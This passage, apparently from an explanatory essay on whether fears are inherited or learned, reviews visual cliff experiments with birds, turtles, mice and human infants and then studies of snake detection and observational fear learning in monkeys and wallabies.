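The tree-nesting ducklings could evidently see the drop, because they ran off the shallow side but jumped outwards from the deep side, as they would when leaving a tree. They did not avoid the deep side, but they did not prefer it either. Kear thought this lack of preference was useful, since a duckling attracted to drops might jump off every cliff it came to.

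Kear had also wondered whether the birds might treat the deep side as water, but the results did not fit this idea. White-eye ducklings, which feed on and under the water, rarely chose the deep side, while wood ducklings, which seldom dive, chose it about half the time.

Ten steps by the same bird are not independent observations, but the contrast also appears in the birds' first choices. Of the 30 partridges, white-eyes and pheasants, 27 went to the shallow side first, compared with 15 of the 30 mandarin, comb and wood ducks. Shared ancestry weakens the evidence, because mandarin and wood ducks are each other's closest relatives and may have inherited their indifference from a single tree-nesting ancestor. The two tree ducks are also close relatives, but they nest in different places. They differed in the predicted direction by only three steps in a hundred, which is far too little to count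 as support.

### Turtles and gulls

Gibson and Walk's aquatic turtles avoided the drop less consistently than the young mammals and chicks. Three-quarters of the turtles chose the shallow side, according to the magazine Nautilus, while Kear puts the figure at 70 per cent. Gibson and Walk suggested that turtles might see depth less well, or that an animal living in water has less reason to avoid a fall.

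Comparisons between turtle species favour the second explanation. In 1904 Robert Yerkes put turtles on raised boards and found that aquatic species readily plunged over the edge, while land species hesitated or refused. In 1964 Aryeh Routtenberg and Stephen Glickman reported that land turtles preferred the shallow side more clearly than aquatic ones did. However, these studies covered only a few species, and an adult turtle's experience of diving could produce the same difference.

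Most gull species nest on the ground, but kittiwakes nest on narrow ledges high above the sea, where a wandering chick would fall to its death. Kittiwake chicks stay still and face the cliff wall. In 1957 the biologist Esther Cullen reported that chicks of the ground-nesting black-headed gull walked off the ledge when she put them in kittiwake nests.

Hailman, in *Cliff-Nesting Adaptations of the Galápagos Swallow-Tailed Gull*, looked for similar traits in another cliff-nesting gull not closely related to the kittiwake. He hatched ten chicks in a dark incubator and tested them on a small visual cliff made from a wooden box. Six chose the shallow side, one ran onto the deep side as soon as he released it, and three stayed on the board for the full ten minutes. When he pushed those three towards the drop, one turned and stepped onto the shallow side, and the other two would not move. If chicks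 chose at random, at least six of the seven that moved unprompted would choose the shallow side about one time in 16, so the evidence is suggestive but weak.

Like cliff-nesting gulls, newly hatched herring gulls, which usually nest on the ground, sometimes avoided an artificial cliff in an experiment by John Emlen that Hailman cites. Emlen's apparatus was too different for a direct comparison, and herring gulls sometimes nest on cliffs themselves. The species differ more clearly in how much their chicks move. *Absence of Parent-Young Recognition in Kittiwakes* also mentions that chicks on narrow ledges move less, and connects this with their parents learning to recognise them later than ground-nesting gulls do. A chick that hardly moves is less likely to fall, even if it cannot see the edge. Natural selection can therefore reduce deaths from falls by changing an animal's general activity,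 and a visual cliff test would not detect this if it only counted chicks that left the board.

### Mice on a high platform

Shang, Xie and colleagues used a real drop to study fear as well as avoidance (*A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*, 2024). They put mice with no experience of heights on an open platform, 20 centimetres square and 30 centimetres above the ground. The mice explored the middle for a few seconds, then stretched towards the edge while keeping their hind feet well back. Some put their heads over the edge and withdrew. After several approaches, the mice stayed in one place and trembled for up to 17 seconds.

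Mice on equally high platforms with transparent or opaque walls did not tremble. They moved more, groomed themselves more often and reared on their hind legs, which mice on the open platform did not do. The mice's hearts also beat faster when the researchers removed the walls and exposed them to the height. The trembling and faster heart rate are evidence of a fear state that a simple choice between two sides cannot provide.

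Shang and colleagues then varied the height of the platform. Most mice climbed or jumped down from platforms lower than 5 centimetres, but very few did so above 10 centimetres, the height at which trembling began. Their fear increased up to about 20 centimetres and then levelled off. In the dark, their behaviour no longer depended on the height. They put their heads over the edge more often and withdrew less, but none left the platform, even when it was only 5 centimetres high. Apparently the mice were wary of the edge because they could feel it, but they needed light to fear the height.

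In the mouse experiments, damaging the balance organs in the inner ear did not reduce the fear of heights, and damage on both sides slightly increased the trembling. These results do not support the theory that the fear comes from unsteadiness, caused by the eyes and the balance organs giving conflicting information when the ground is far away.

### A circuit for height

The team looked for the circuit by silencing one brain region at a time. They used a virus to give neurons an artificial receptor, then injected a drug that acts on this receptor and suppresses the cells. The main results were:

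| Region silenced or removed | Effect on the open platform |
|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | No change |
| Superior colliculus | More fear |
| vLGN | More exploration at the edge, less trembling |
| Lateral and ventrolateral periaqueductal grey | Most mice fell, jumped or hung from the edge |

Mice without a primary visual cortex, which helps to form detailed images, remained afraid of heights. Shang and colleagues therefore call the fear "non-image-forming", meaning that it depends on simpler information, perhaps a broad bright area in the lower part of the view. They propose that the vLGN receives this information from the eye and sends signals to the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region whose upper part starts escape from looming shadows. Most of the vLGN cells involved are inhibitory, so they probably excite the periaqueductal grey indirectly, by suppressing other inhibitory cells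 there. Blocking only the connection between the two regions reduced the mice's fear of heights but not their learned fear of a place where they had received a shock.

Activity in the superior colliculus makes mice flee a looming disc but reduces their fear on the platform. Activity in the vLGN has the opposite effects, stopping mice from fleeing the disc and increasing their fear of heights. The two unlearned fears therefore do not come from one general danger detector. The opposite effects would make sense, since running helps a mouse escape a hawk but is dangerous at the edge of a drop.

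The test that silenced only inhibitory vLGN cells used only three mice per group, and so did the recordings of those cells. The control mice received salt water instead of the drug, so the drug itself might have affected behaviour, though a general side effect is unlikely to have increased fear in one experiment and reduced it in another. The researchers disabled the visual cortex and the colliculus in separate animals, so each region might have compensated for the loss of the other. If so, the experiments don't show whether the fear needs an image. All the circuit experiments used males, although females showed similar anxiety on the platform.

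The mice were also adults, between two and five months old. They had never been on a high platform, but unlike a day-old goat on the visual cliff, they had plenty of experience seeing and moving around. Laboratory mice often climb the bars of their cage lids, so some may have had minor falls.

Experience on the platform made the fear stronger. When mice returned two days after their first half-hour there, they moved less, and they trembled sooner and for longer. The increase also appeared on a platform of a different colour in different surroundings, and after a gap of 30 days. Falls probably did not cause it, because so few mice left a platform of this height. By contrast, mice can learn to ignore a harmless looming disc.

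## How human infants come to avoid heights

Human babies, unlike goats, cannot take the visual cliff test on their first day, because they do not crawl until they are several months old. Gibson and Walk therefore tested 36 babies who could crawl. The babies would not leave the centre board on their own, so their mothers called them from each side in turn. Rodkey reports that 27 left the board and only three of these crawled onto the deep side.

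In Scientific American, Gibson and Walk presented this as part of a general pattern in which every species tested seemed to avoid a drop as soon as it could move about. But the babies were between 6 and 14 months old, and many had probably been crawling for weeks. The test could not show whether they had been wary of drops from birth, had become wary as their brains matured, or had learned to be wary while crawling.

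Walk's *Two types of depth discrimination by the human infant* (1969) shows that a baby can see a drop and still crawl over it. In one test, the mother called from the end of the centre board, so the baby could reach her across either side. When the pattern on the deep side lay 25 centimetres or more below the glass, over 90 per cent of babies took the shallow side. In the other test, she called from across the deep side, so the baby had to cross it to reach her:

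| Apparent drop | Babies under 10 months who crossed | Babies of 10 months or more who crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 102 cm | 8% | 7% |
| 51 cm | 32% | 22% |
| 25 cm | 65% | 21% |
| 13 cm | 92% | 77% |
| None | 100% | 83% |

When the drop was 25 centimetres, most of the younger babies crossed it, although babies of their age almost always preferred the shallow side when they had a choice. Walk attributed the age difference to older babies' sharper perception of motion. The older babies had probably also been crawling for longer, so his results cannot separate the effect of age from that of crawling experience. Some of them refused to cross even when there was no drop, so a refusal is not always a response to depth.

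### Heart rates before crawling

To study babies who could not yet crawl, the psychologist Joseph Campos and his colleagues lowered them onto the glass and measured their heart rates. A baby's heart tends to slow down when something interests it and speed up when something frightens it. In a chapter of Slater and Quinn's *Developmental Psychology* (2012), the psychologists Karen Adolph and Kari Kretch compare the results of several such studies:

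| Age | Heart rate on the deep side |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3.5 months | Slower |
| 5 months | No change |
| 9 months | Faster in one study, slower in another |
| 12 months | Faster |
| 15 months | No difference |

The youngest babies apparently noticed the deep side of the visual cliff but showed no sign of fearing it. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes similar evidence from six-month-olds who could not yet crawl. When an experimenter lowered these babies towards the shallow side, they stretched out their arms to meet the surface. Above the deep side they did not, and they landed happily on their bellies. Babies can therefore see depth months before they avoid it, so learning to see it cannot be what makes them wary.

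The results for older babies are harder to interpret. Anderson and colleagues describe a clear shift from slower to faster heart rates once babies begin to move around, but Adolph and Kretch consider the evidence too inconsistent to show this. Facial expressions are also inconclusive, since different teams have reported fearful faces, neutral faces and smiles on the visual cliff. The remaining evidence is avoidance, which does not by itself show fear.

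### Crawling experience

Mothers often say that in the first weeks of crawling, their babies would have gone over the edge of a bed or staircase if nobody had stopped them. According to Anderson and colleagues, mothers also report that babies begin to avoid such edges within two to four weeks of starting to crawl. In 1984 Bennett Bertenthal, Campos and Karen Barrett found a similar change on the visual cliff. *Specificity of Learning* (Adolph, 2000) gives their figures for babies between 7.5 and 8.5 months old. Of those who had been crawling for about 11 days, 35 per cent avoided the deep side, compared with 65 per cent of those who had been crawling for about 41 days.

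Campos, Bertenthal and Rosanne Kermoian brought together four studies of babies' wariness of heights in *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992). Among babies of the same age, those with more experience of moving around were warier of heights. Babies who could not crawl but had moved around in a wheeled baby walker also showed signs of wariness. One baby with an orthopaedic disability showed none as long as he could not move about by himself. One child's case is weak evidence, but it suggests that growing older may not be enough to produce this wariness.

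John Richards and Nancy Rader reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the age at which a baby began to crawl predicted avoidance better than the number of days it had been crawling. Babies who started later were more likely to avoid the deep side. Rader and her colleagues suggested that the visual control of crawling matures at a certain age. A baby who starts crawling before then might come to rely on touch and cross the deep side because the glass feels solid.

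The disagreement is hard to resolve by observation alone, because a baby's age at the test is its age when it began to crawl plus the time it has been crawling. Of two babies tested at nine months, one that began to crawl at six months has three months of experience, while one that began at eight months has only one. The early crawler should be warier if practice creates wariness, and the late crawler should be warier if Richards and Rader are right. But even a clear difference could have another cause, since babies who crawl early may also differ in temperament or in how quickly their brains develop.

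Studies with baby walkers did not resolve the question either. Rader and her colleagues gave babies who could not yet crawl a month of practice in walkers, and the babies still rolled over the deep side. They also found that babies who could crawl hesitated to cross the deep side on hands and knees, but in a walker crossed it as quickly as the shallow side.

### Babies who drive

In an experiment published in 2013, Audun Dahl, Campos and colleagues tried to separate the effects of movement from those of age by deciding which babies would move. They were testing Bertenthal and Campos's theory of how movement could create wariness of heights. The theory concerns visual proprioception, the sense of one's own movement that comes from sight. Because of it, passengers on a stationary train can feel that they are moving when the train beside them pulls out.

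When a baby crawls forward, the floor and walls stream backwards at the edges of its view. A carried baby sees no such regular pattern, because it may face any direction as the adult walks. According to the theory, crawling teaches babies to use this streaming to keep their balance. At the edge of a drop, the nearest visible surface is suddenly far away and hardly appears to move. The baby loses visual information it has come to rely on, which makes it feel unsteady and wary.

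The researchers measured visual proprioception in a small room with movable side walls. Each baby sat in the room while the walls slid, and sensors under the seat recorded how much the baby swayed. Among babies who had just begun to crawl, those who swayed more closely in time with the walls were more likely to avoid the deep side of the visual cliff. Their swaying did not predict whether they avoided the shallow side.

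In the main experiment, the team tested babies who could not yet crawl. Some of them learned to drive a small motorised cart by pulling a joystick. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights* reports that their training took place over 15 days. Afterwards, the drivers swayed more with the moving walls than untrained babies did, and their hearts sped up more on the deep side than on the shallow side. As the theory predicted, the difference in heart rate appeared only to the extent that driving had made a baby more responsive to the walls.

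This is the strongest evidence that moving around contributes to wariness, because the babies' experience did not depend on how early they started crawling. But because they could not crawl, the main measure was heart rate, which had given inconsistent results in earlier studies. Some babies who had never driven also responded strongly to the moving walls, and their heart rates also showed more signs of wariness. Anderson and colleagues conclude that babies usually develop wariness by moving independently, but can develop it in other ways.

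The experiment also did not directly change what babies saw at the edge. In a later study, the researchers built a corridor over the deep side, with walls that were either plain white or covered in patterned fabric. Patterned walls should restore the visual streaming that a baby loses at a drop, without making the glass look more solid. In preliminary results, babies with more than six weeks of crawling experience were more likely to cross when the walls were patterned.

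### New walkers at a real edge

Adolph thinks that babies learn what their bodies can do, rather than learning to fear heights. She bases this on Eleanor Gibson's later work on affordances, the actions a surface or object makes possible for a particular body. A 15-centimetre step, for example, is walkable for an adult but not for most one-year-olds.

The glass on the visual cliff makes it hard to measure how accurately babies judge drops. Babies can pat the surface and discover that it is solid, and they avoid it less on repeated trials. In one study, babies who had played with transparent boxes at home did not avoid the deep side at all. Researchers therefore usually test each baby on the deep side only once, which is too few trials to measure accuracy. Adolph removed the glass and had an experimenter walk beside the baby to catch it if it fell.

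In her 2000 experiment, 19 nine-month-olds faced a gap up to 90 centimetres wide and 76 centimetres deep, with a toy on the other side. They had been able to sit for an average of 104 days but to crawl for only 45. When sitting, they refused to reach for the toy at close to the distances where they would have fallen. On hands and knees, they greatly overestimated how far they could reach, and six of them crawled over the edge at every gap width, including the widest. A baby with a general fear of heights should have been cautious in both positions.

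In *Cliff or Step?*, Kretch and Adolph (2012) tested whether experienced crawlers lose their caution when they start to walk. They lowered one platform beside another to create drops of up to 90 centimetres. For each baby, they first found the largest drop it could usually manage, then tested it on smaller and larger ones. The 16 experienced crawlers, aged 12 months, rarely tried a drop even one to three centimetres beyond their ability. The 17 new walkers, also 12 months old, repeatedly walked over the edge, attempting 75 per cent of drops that were nine centimetres too high for them and 50 per cent of 90-centimetre drops, which were taller than they were.

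The third group was 18 experienced walkers, aged 18 months. They refused to walk over drops that were too high, but often sat down and slid or backed over the edge feet first, including on 41 per cent of trials at 90 centimetres. A press release from SRCD, *Infants' Avoidance of Drop-Off Reflects Specific Motor Ability, Not Fear* (2012), treats this as evidence that they were not afraid. The behaviour suggests that they were not too frightened to approach the drop, but a mildly frightened child might also choose the safest way down.

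Other experiments with slopes support the idea that babies judge their own abilities. Experienced walkers adjusted their judgments of the same slopes when researchers gave them weighted vests or slippery shoes. In an interview for The World's *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015), Adolph said that babies go through separate periods of learning when they sit, crawl, move sideways along furniture and walk, and argued that a general fear would not have to develop four times.

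Kretch and Adolph also encouraged babies to cross bridges of different widths over small and large drops. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the babies were less willing to cross narrow bridges, where the risk of falling was greater, but the height of the drop made no difference. This is a serious gap in their caution, because a long fall is much more likely to kill than a short one.

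Contrary to this account, David Witherington and colleagues found in 2005 that new walkers avoided the deep side of the visual cliff even more than experienced crawlers of the same age. Adolph and Kretch suggest that the glass might explain the difference. A baby can put its weight on the glass, retreat and still count as having avoided the drop, but on a real edge it would have fallen. Alternatively, babies on the real platforms may have learned to expect a rescue. Adolph replies that babies tested repeatedly over several months became more cautious.

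### Why falls teach babies so little

Babies learn little about drops from falling. In the 2000 experiment, babies who fell into a gap faced the same gap on the next trial. They tried to cross it again on 88 per cent of these trials, although most babies had fussed when they fell. Babies who had fallen more at home were no more cautious in the laboratory.

In Joh and Adolph (2006), *Learning from falling*, children between 15 and 39 months old walked into a clearly marked pit of soft foam. Many had to fall several times before they began to avoid it, though older children were more likely to learn after one fall, as adults did. Young children therefore do not seem to learn to avoid falls from a single trial, the way Seligman learned to avoid sauce béarnaise.

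A possible reason is that most of a baby's falls are harmless. According to *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, babies aged 12 to 19 months average 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. A baby that treated every fall as a warning would soon stop trying to walk. A lesson about a particular distance would also quickly become outdated, because babies' bodies and skills change from week to week.

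### A mother's face

Babies might also learn about a drop from an adult who knows it is dangerous. In 1985 James Sorce, Robert Emde, Campos and Mary Klinnert tested this with 12-month-olds on a visual cliff with an apparent drop of 30 centimetres. They chose this height because it had made babies in earlier trials hesitate and look at their mothers. Each mother stood on the far side and silently held a facial expression. When she looked happy, 74 per cent of babies crossed, but none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid did.

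Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, point out that 11 of the 17 babies had moved onto the deep side before they retreated, so they would have fallen at a real edge. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a single look can stop a baby at an edge. Most babies did not look at their mothers before crossing, and about 40 per cent of those originally tested did not complete the study. Later researchers could not reproduce the strong effect of facial expressions alone, although babies were more likely to cross when their mothers also spoke to them.

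Karasik and colleagues tested the same idea with a real, adjustable drop and 30 babies. Mothers encouraged or discouraged their babies with any words, gestures and expressions they liked, but without toys or food. The largest drop a baby could manage averaged 12 centimetres for experienced crawlers, 5.4 for new walkers and 16.1 for experienced walkers. The researchers then tested each baby on several heights, including one six centimetres above that baby's limit and the full 90 centimetres.

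The experienced walkers followed their mothers' advice only at the limit of their ability, where they could not easily tell whether they would succeed. The experienced crawlers followed it there and on safe drops. Both groups rarely tried to crawl or walk over dangerous drops, even when their mothers encouraged them. New walkers were the ones who most needed advice, but they used it inconsistently:

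| Drop | New walkers' attempts when encouraged | New walkers' attempts when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm beyond their ability | 55% of trials | 64% of trials |
| 90 cm | 45% of trials | 30% of trials |

These percentages are imprecise because there were only ten new walkers, but their mothers' warnings clearly did not keep them safe. Anderson and colleagues also doubt that facial expressions explain how wariness begins, because babies become wary before they start using such expressions for guidance.

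### Childhood falls and later fear

In 1998 Richie Poulton and colleagues tested whether people learn to fear heights from bad falls, using data from a long-running study of about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Children who had suffered injuries such as fractures or deep cuts in falls before the age of nine were no more likely than others to fear heights at 11 or 18. Injurious falls between the ages of five and nine were more common among those who did not fear heights at 18 than among those who did.

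The researchers followed the children over time, so the result did not depend on frightened adults remembering old accidents. It fits the idea that a fear of heights can develop without a bad fall. But low fear could also have caused the accidents, because children with little fear climb more trees.

This could even hide a real effect of falling. Suppose 500 children are bold and 500 are wary. By the age of nine, 20 per cent of the bold children and 4 per cent of the wary ones have had a serious fall. Without a fall, 10 per cent of bold children and 30 per cent of wary ones would fear heights at 18, and a fall raises each figure by five percentage points. Of the 120 children who fell, 22 would then fear heights, or about 18 per cent. Of the 880 who did not fall, 184 would, or about 21 per cent. Falling would appear to protect against fear, even though it made fear more common in both groups.

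The study also has no data on fatal falls. So few children in a sample of this size die from falls that omitting them can hardly have changed the result. But the omission matters for the evolutionary question, since fatal falls may have removed many of the least cautious children among our ancestors. A study of survivors can measure what people learn from falls, but not how strongly falls selected for caution.

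### Where an inherited prior could lie

If fear of heights matures by itself, the danger prior could lie in circuits that develop on a timetable, much as the mouse's alarm at looming shadows appears some days after its eyes open. Richards and Rader's findings and the Dunedin study fit this reading. But maturation alone does not explain why driving a cart made babies warier than babies who had not driven one, or why cautious crawlers walk off a cliff a few weeks later. A fear of heights might still mature later in childhood, after babies have learned to avoid drops in other ways.

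If movement calibrates the fear, babies need not inherit any response to height itself. They might inherit an unpleasant reaction to feeling unsteady, and learn by moving which sights normally accompany steadiness. A drop would then trigger the reaction because those sights disappear. This reading is supported by the moving room, where babies with experience of moving around also reacted negatively to the sliding walls, although there was no drop. Its main difficulty is that new walkers readily step over real edges. Perhaps babies have to recalibrate when they stand up, because their eyes are higher and their bodies sway differently, but the cart experiment did not test this.

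In *Fear of Heights in Infants?* (2014), Adolph, Kretch and Vanessa LoBue argue that there is no compelling evidence that babies fear heights. If babies are not afraid, any inherited prior would have to lie in more general tendencies, such as disliking a loss of balance and exploring an unfamiliar surface before moving onto it. This view best explains why experienced crawlers judge a real drop so precisely, and why they have to learn again when they start walking. It explains less convincingly why babies' hearts speed up when an experimenter lowers them over a drop. A baby that calmly judges an edge might still be afraid when someone else moves it over the drop.

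The evidence therefore favours an inherited readiness to learn from movement over a ready-made fear of heights, at least in the first 18 months. This leaves babies unprotected each time they learn a new way to move, so they depend on adults to carry, watch and catch them. Dahl and colleagues suggest that the delay in avoiding heights also has a benefit, because babies explore more when they worry less about the consequences. *Infant Drowning Prevention* describes a similar delay near water, where babies can crawl to the edge before they perceive that the surface will not support them.

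## Snakes: fast detection and fear learned from others

Babies seem to inherit a readiness to learn about drops rather than a fully formed fear of heights. Researchers can test the same possibility more easily with snakes, because they can raise monkeys that have never seen one and control what the monkeys learn. Writers often combine three claims: primates notice snakes quickly, fear them without having to learn, and learn to fear them easily. Any of these could be true without the others. Birdwatchers notice birds quickly without fearing them, and a monkey might be indifferent to snakes until it sees another monkey panic at one.

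### Snake detection theory

The anthropologist Lynne Isbell argues that snakes shaped the way primates see. According to her snake detection theory, constricting snakes preyed on the earliest primates, and those that saw a snake before it struck left more descendants. Venomous snakes appeared later and favoured the better vision of monkeys, apes and humans. She thinks primates responded with better sight because of where they rested, according to UC Davis' *Why Do We Fear Snakes?* Like other early mammals, they were active at night, but they rested by day in sunlit trees instead of burrows, so good vision could save them.

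Primates in Africa and Asia, where cobras live, have evolved some immunity to cobra venom, while those in Madagascar and South America, which have no cobras, have none. This suggests that cobras killed enough primates for immunity to evolve, although some of the victims may have been attacking the snakes. It does not show that snakes improved primates' eyesight, which has other uses. Soares, Isbell and colleagues suggest that the fast visual pathway in Isbell's theory also guides primates' hands when they leap for branches. A monkey that misses a branch may fall to its death, so leaping could have favoured the same pathway.

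### Neurons that respond to snakes

That pathway runs from the superior colliculus, which helps to start a mouse's flight from a looming disc, to the pulvinar, a group of neurons deep in the brain that directs visual attention. In *Testing the snake-detection hypothesis* (2013), Quan Van Le, Isbell and colleagues recorded pulvinar neurons in macaques that had never encountered a snake. Some of these neurons responded selectively to pictures of snakes. They responded faster and more strongly to snakes than to angry monkey faces, monkey hands or geometrical shapes. In *Monkey Pulvinar Neurons Fire Differentially to Snake Postures* (2014), Van Le, Isbell and colleagues found that pulvinar activity also depended on whether the pictured snake was poised to strike.

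The monkeys cannot have acquired this selectivity by meeting snakes, but it need not arise in the pulvinar. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* points out that the pulvinar also receives dense connections from parts of the cortex that analyse faces and complex shapes, and these might supply the information about snakes. Speed is the main argument against this. Soares and colleagues cite recordings in which neurons in the colliculus and pulvinar responded to faces and threats in as little as 25 and 40 milliseconds, sooner than the visual cortex.

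Even if monkeys do have a snake detector, that would not prove that they fear snakes without learning. Soares and colleagues themselves distinguish detection from fear, noting that primates sometimes gather to harass snakes and have long preyed on them. A monkey needs to see a snake quickly whether it flees or attacks.

### Finding snakes in pictures

In a visual search test, people look at a grid of pictures and press a key when they find the one that differs. Adults and young children find a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes, and laboratory-reared macaques that have never encountered snakes also find them quickly. But Coelho, Suttiwan and colleagues (2019), in *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?*, give several reasons why these results may have little to do with danger.

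Comparing snakes with flowers also compares animals with non-animals, and people notice changes to animals faster than changes to objects, even objects that can move, such as cars. Most studies also did not match the pictures in contrast and fineness of detail, which affect how quickly the brain processes an image. A snake's curved shape may matter too, because people find a curved line among straight ones faster than a straight line among curved ones. In one direct comparison, modern threats such as guns caught people's attention faster than snakes did. Natural selection has had little time to shape how people detect guns, so learning alone can make a danger easy to spot.

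Comparing snakes with other animals removes some of these problems. *Snake scales, partial exposure, and the Snake Detection Theory* (Van Strien and Isbell, 2017) measured electrical activity over the back of people's heads while they watched rapid sequences of close-up photographs. Between 225 and 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a signal associated with early visual attention was largest for snake skin, smaller for lizard skin and smallest for bird plumage. The volunteers had presumably already learned about snakes, so the result cannot show whether they inherited the bias.

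Even if people notice snakes because of their curves or scales, they might have inherited the bias, since the alarm mice show at looming shapes also depends on a simple feature. The visual confounds are therefore stronger evidence against an inherited image of a snake than against an inherited sensitivity to features that snakes usually have.

Snakes may also affect what people do after looking away from them. In *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes*, Landová, Štolhoferová and colleagues (2023) put a picture of an animal in the middle of a screen while people searched for an unrelated target. The animal shown did not significantly affect how soon they first looked at the target. But people with little fear of spiders took about 10 per cent longer to press the response key when the animal was a snake than when it was a crab. The delay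 must therefore have come mainly from responding to the target rather than finding it.

### From the laboratory to the footpath

Quick detection helps only if it prevents bites. Coelho and colleagues report that snakes usually strike in less than 100 milliseconds, while people take about 400 milliseconds to press a key after seeing a picture of one. Nobody can dodge a strike once it has begun, so people have to notice the snake before they are within reach, which is about 60 centimetres for a defensive strike.

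A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 56 centimetres in 400 milliseconds, so they must notice the snake from about 1.2 metres away to stop outside its reach. Reacting 50 milliseconds sooner would shorten that distance by only 7 centimetres. That could occasionally prevent a bite, but noticing the snake at all matters much more, and people often fail to. Observers with over 20 years' experience missed more than three-quarters of the snakes above ground in a flat area with little vegetation.

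Many bites also happen when eyesight helps little. The common krait, an Asian snake with a deadly bite, enters houses at night and bites people who move in their sleep. Russell's viper mostly bites people who step on it. These cases weaken the claim that all dangerous snakes selected for better vision. But bite records omit snakes that people saw in time, and Coelho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would need to know how many strikes people avoid.

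Coelho and colleagues suggest returning to Schleidt's explanation of why young turkeys fear hawks. On this view, primates would start with a broad alarm at many animals and gradually learn to ignore the harmless ones. Young white-faced capuchins give alarm calls at a wider range of harmless animals than adults do, which fits this view. But the explanation predicts that monkeys with no experience of snakes should fear them most, and experiments with rhesus monkeys found the opposite.

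### Wild-reared and laboratory-reared monkeys

In a 1980 study, Susan Mineka and two colleagues tested ten wild-reared and ten laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys. Each monkey had to reach past a snake or a snake-like object to get food. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, most of the wild-reared monkeys were considerably afraid of real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared ones reacted only very mildly. This suggests that rhesus monkeys learn to fear snakes but does not prove it, because the two groups' lives had differed in many other ways.

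Other researchers describe the fear as innate. *Neuronal mechanism of innate rapid processing of threating animacy cue in primates* cites evidence that monkeys that have never seen snakes tend to avoid snake models, and *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex* treats captive marmosets' reaction to a model snake as an innate fear. Researchers may disagree partly because species differ and partly because they count different things as fear. For example, an inexperienced rhesus monkey might be slightly wary of a snake and still reach over it for food.

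The laboratory-reared monkeys could quickly learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys. In an experiment published in 1984, monkeys that did not fear snakes watched their parents react fearfully to real, toy and model snakes. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* reports that five of the six observers readily acquired the fear, which extended to new places. Learning by watching avoids the main danger of trial and error, which is being bitten.

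A monkey can learn to fear snakes from another monkey in a single session. In a later series of experiments, Mineka and Cook found that all observers showed distress when they first watched a frightened monkey, but only those that could also see the snake stayed distressed in later sessions. The others had apparently grown used to seeing another monkey's fear, which suggests that the observers who could see the snake had begun to fear it themselves.

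### The same fear, with a snake or a flower

Watching a frightened companion might make a monkey afraid of any object nearby. To show that monkeys learn to fear snakes more readily, an experimenter must pair the same display of fear with a harmless object, such as a flower. This is difficult with live monkeys because they don't normally panic at flowers, and the displays must match because the strength of the fear shown strongly affects how much an observer learns.

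In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) solved this problem with video. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the film to replace these with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Both versions showed identical behaviour, so only the object could explain a difference in what observers learned.

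The 22 observers had grown up in the laboratory without seeing snakes or flowers. Before training, each reached over either toy snakes or flowers to get a treat, and neither object disturbed them much. One group then watched the snake version and the other the flower version, in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each session included 12 one-minute scenes of fear, so every observer saw 144 minutes in total. Shorter scenes showed the filmed monkeys calmly reaching over wooden blocks.

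Afterwards, the observers that had watched the snake version took significantly longer to reach over toy snakes than over blocks. They also showed more signs of distress, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. Those that had watched the flower version still reached over flowers as quickly as over blocks, even though the flowers were more conspicuous to humans than the dull toy snakes.

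Flowers are a poor match for snakes because they are not animals, so Cook and Mineka repeated the experiment with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Each new film alternated six one-minute scenes of a monkey panicking at one toy with six of a monkey staying calm near the other, so all 20 observers saw both toys and the same amount of fear. Monkeys that saw panic at the crocodile learned to fear it, but those that saw panic at the rabbit learned to fear neither toy and were less distressed by the rabbit than before.

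The monkeys that watched filmed monkeys panic at the rabbit did not then fear the crocodile. They should have if the sight of fear simply made them nervous, whatever the filmed monkeys had reacted to. Cook and Mineka also cite an experiment in which monkeys learned to use toy snakes and flowers as signals for a food reward at fairly similar rates. Monkeys could evidently learn about flowers, but did not easily learn to fear them.

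### What the videos leave open

The experiments do not show which feature makes a snake easy to fear. The toys had no smell and did not move, so sliminess and sudden movement cannot explain the result. Monkeys might learn more readily to fear animals unlike themselves, since a toy rabbit has fur, as monkeys do, and a crocodile does not. Cook and Mineka doubt that this explanation holds for people, because people commonly fear rats but seldom fear ladybirds.

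The filmed monkeys were also always reacting to a snake. If monkeys respond to snakes in a distinctive way, their reaction might have matched a toy snake or crocodile better than a flower. With about 20 observers in each experiment, a failure to learn does not prove that monkeys cannot learn to fear flowers.

The evolutionary explanation is plausible because rhesus monkeys evolved among cobras and other venomous snakes. There is much less evidence that crocodiles hunted them, and their fear of the toy crocodile may extend from a bias about snakes. Cook and Mineka propose testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes. If those species learned to fear snakes just as selectively, ancestral danger would be a poor explanation.

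### Wallabies, foxes and goats

Andrea Griffin and colleagues found similar selectivity in tammar wallabies. They paired the appearance of a model fox with a simulated capture by a person, and the wallabies became warier of the fox. Their caution extended to a model cat but not to a goat. When the team paired the goat with capture, the wallabies did not become comparably wary of it. Untrained wallabies could also learn to be wary of the fox by watching a trained companion.

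Foxes reached Australia only in the nineteenth century, so the wallabies probably did not inherit a bias about foxes. They may instead be prepared to learn about features that foxes share with older predators. The trained wallabies experienced something unpleasant themselves, unlike the monkeys that watched edited videos, which suggests that selective learning is not limited to learning from others.

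### Snakes, spiders and babies

In 2009 Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue showed babies films of snakes and other animals while playing a frightened or a happy voice. The babies looked longer at the snakes when the voice sounded frightened. The effect appeared with moving snakes but not with still pictures. It suggests that babies match snakes with fearful voices, but it doesn't show that they are afraid of snakes.

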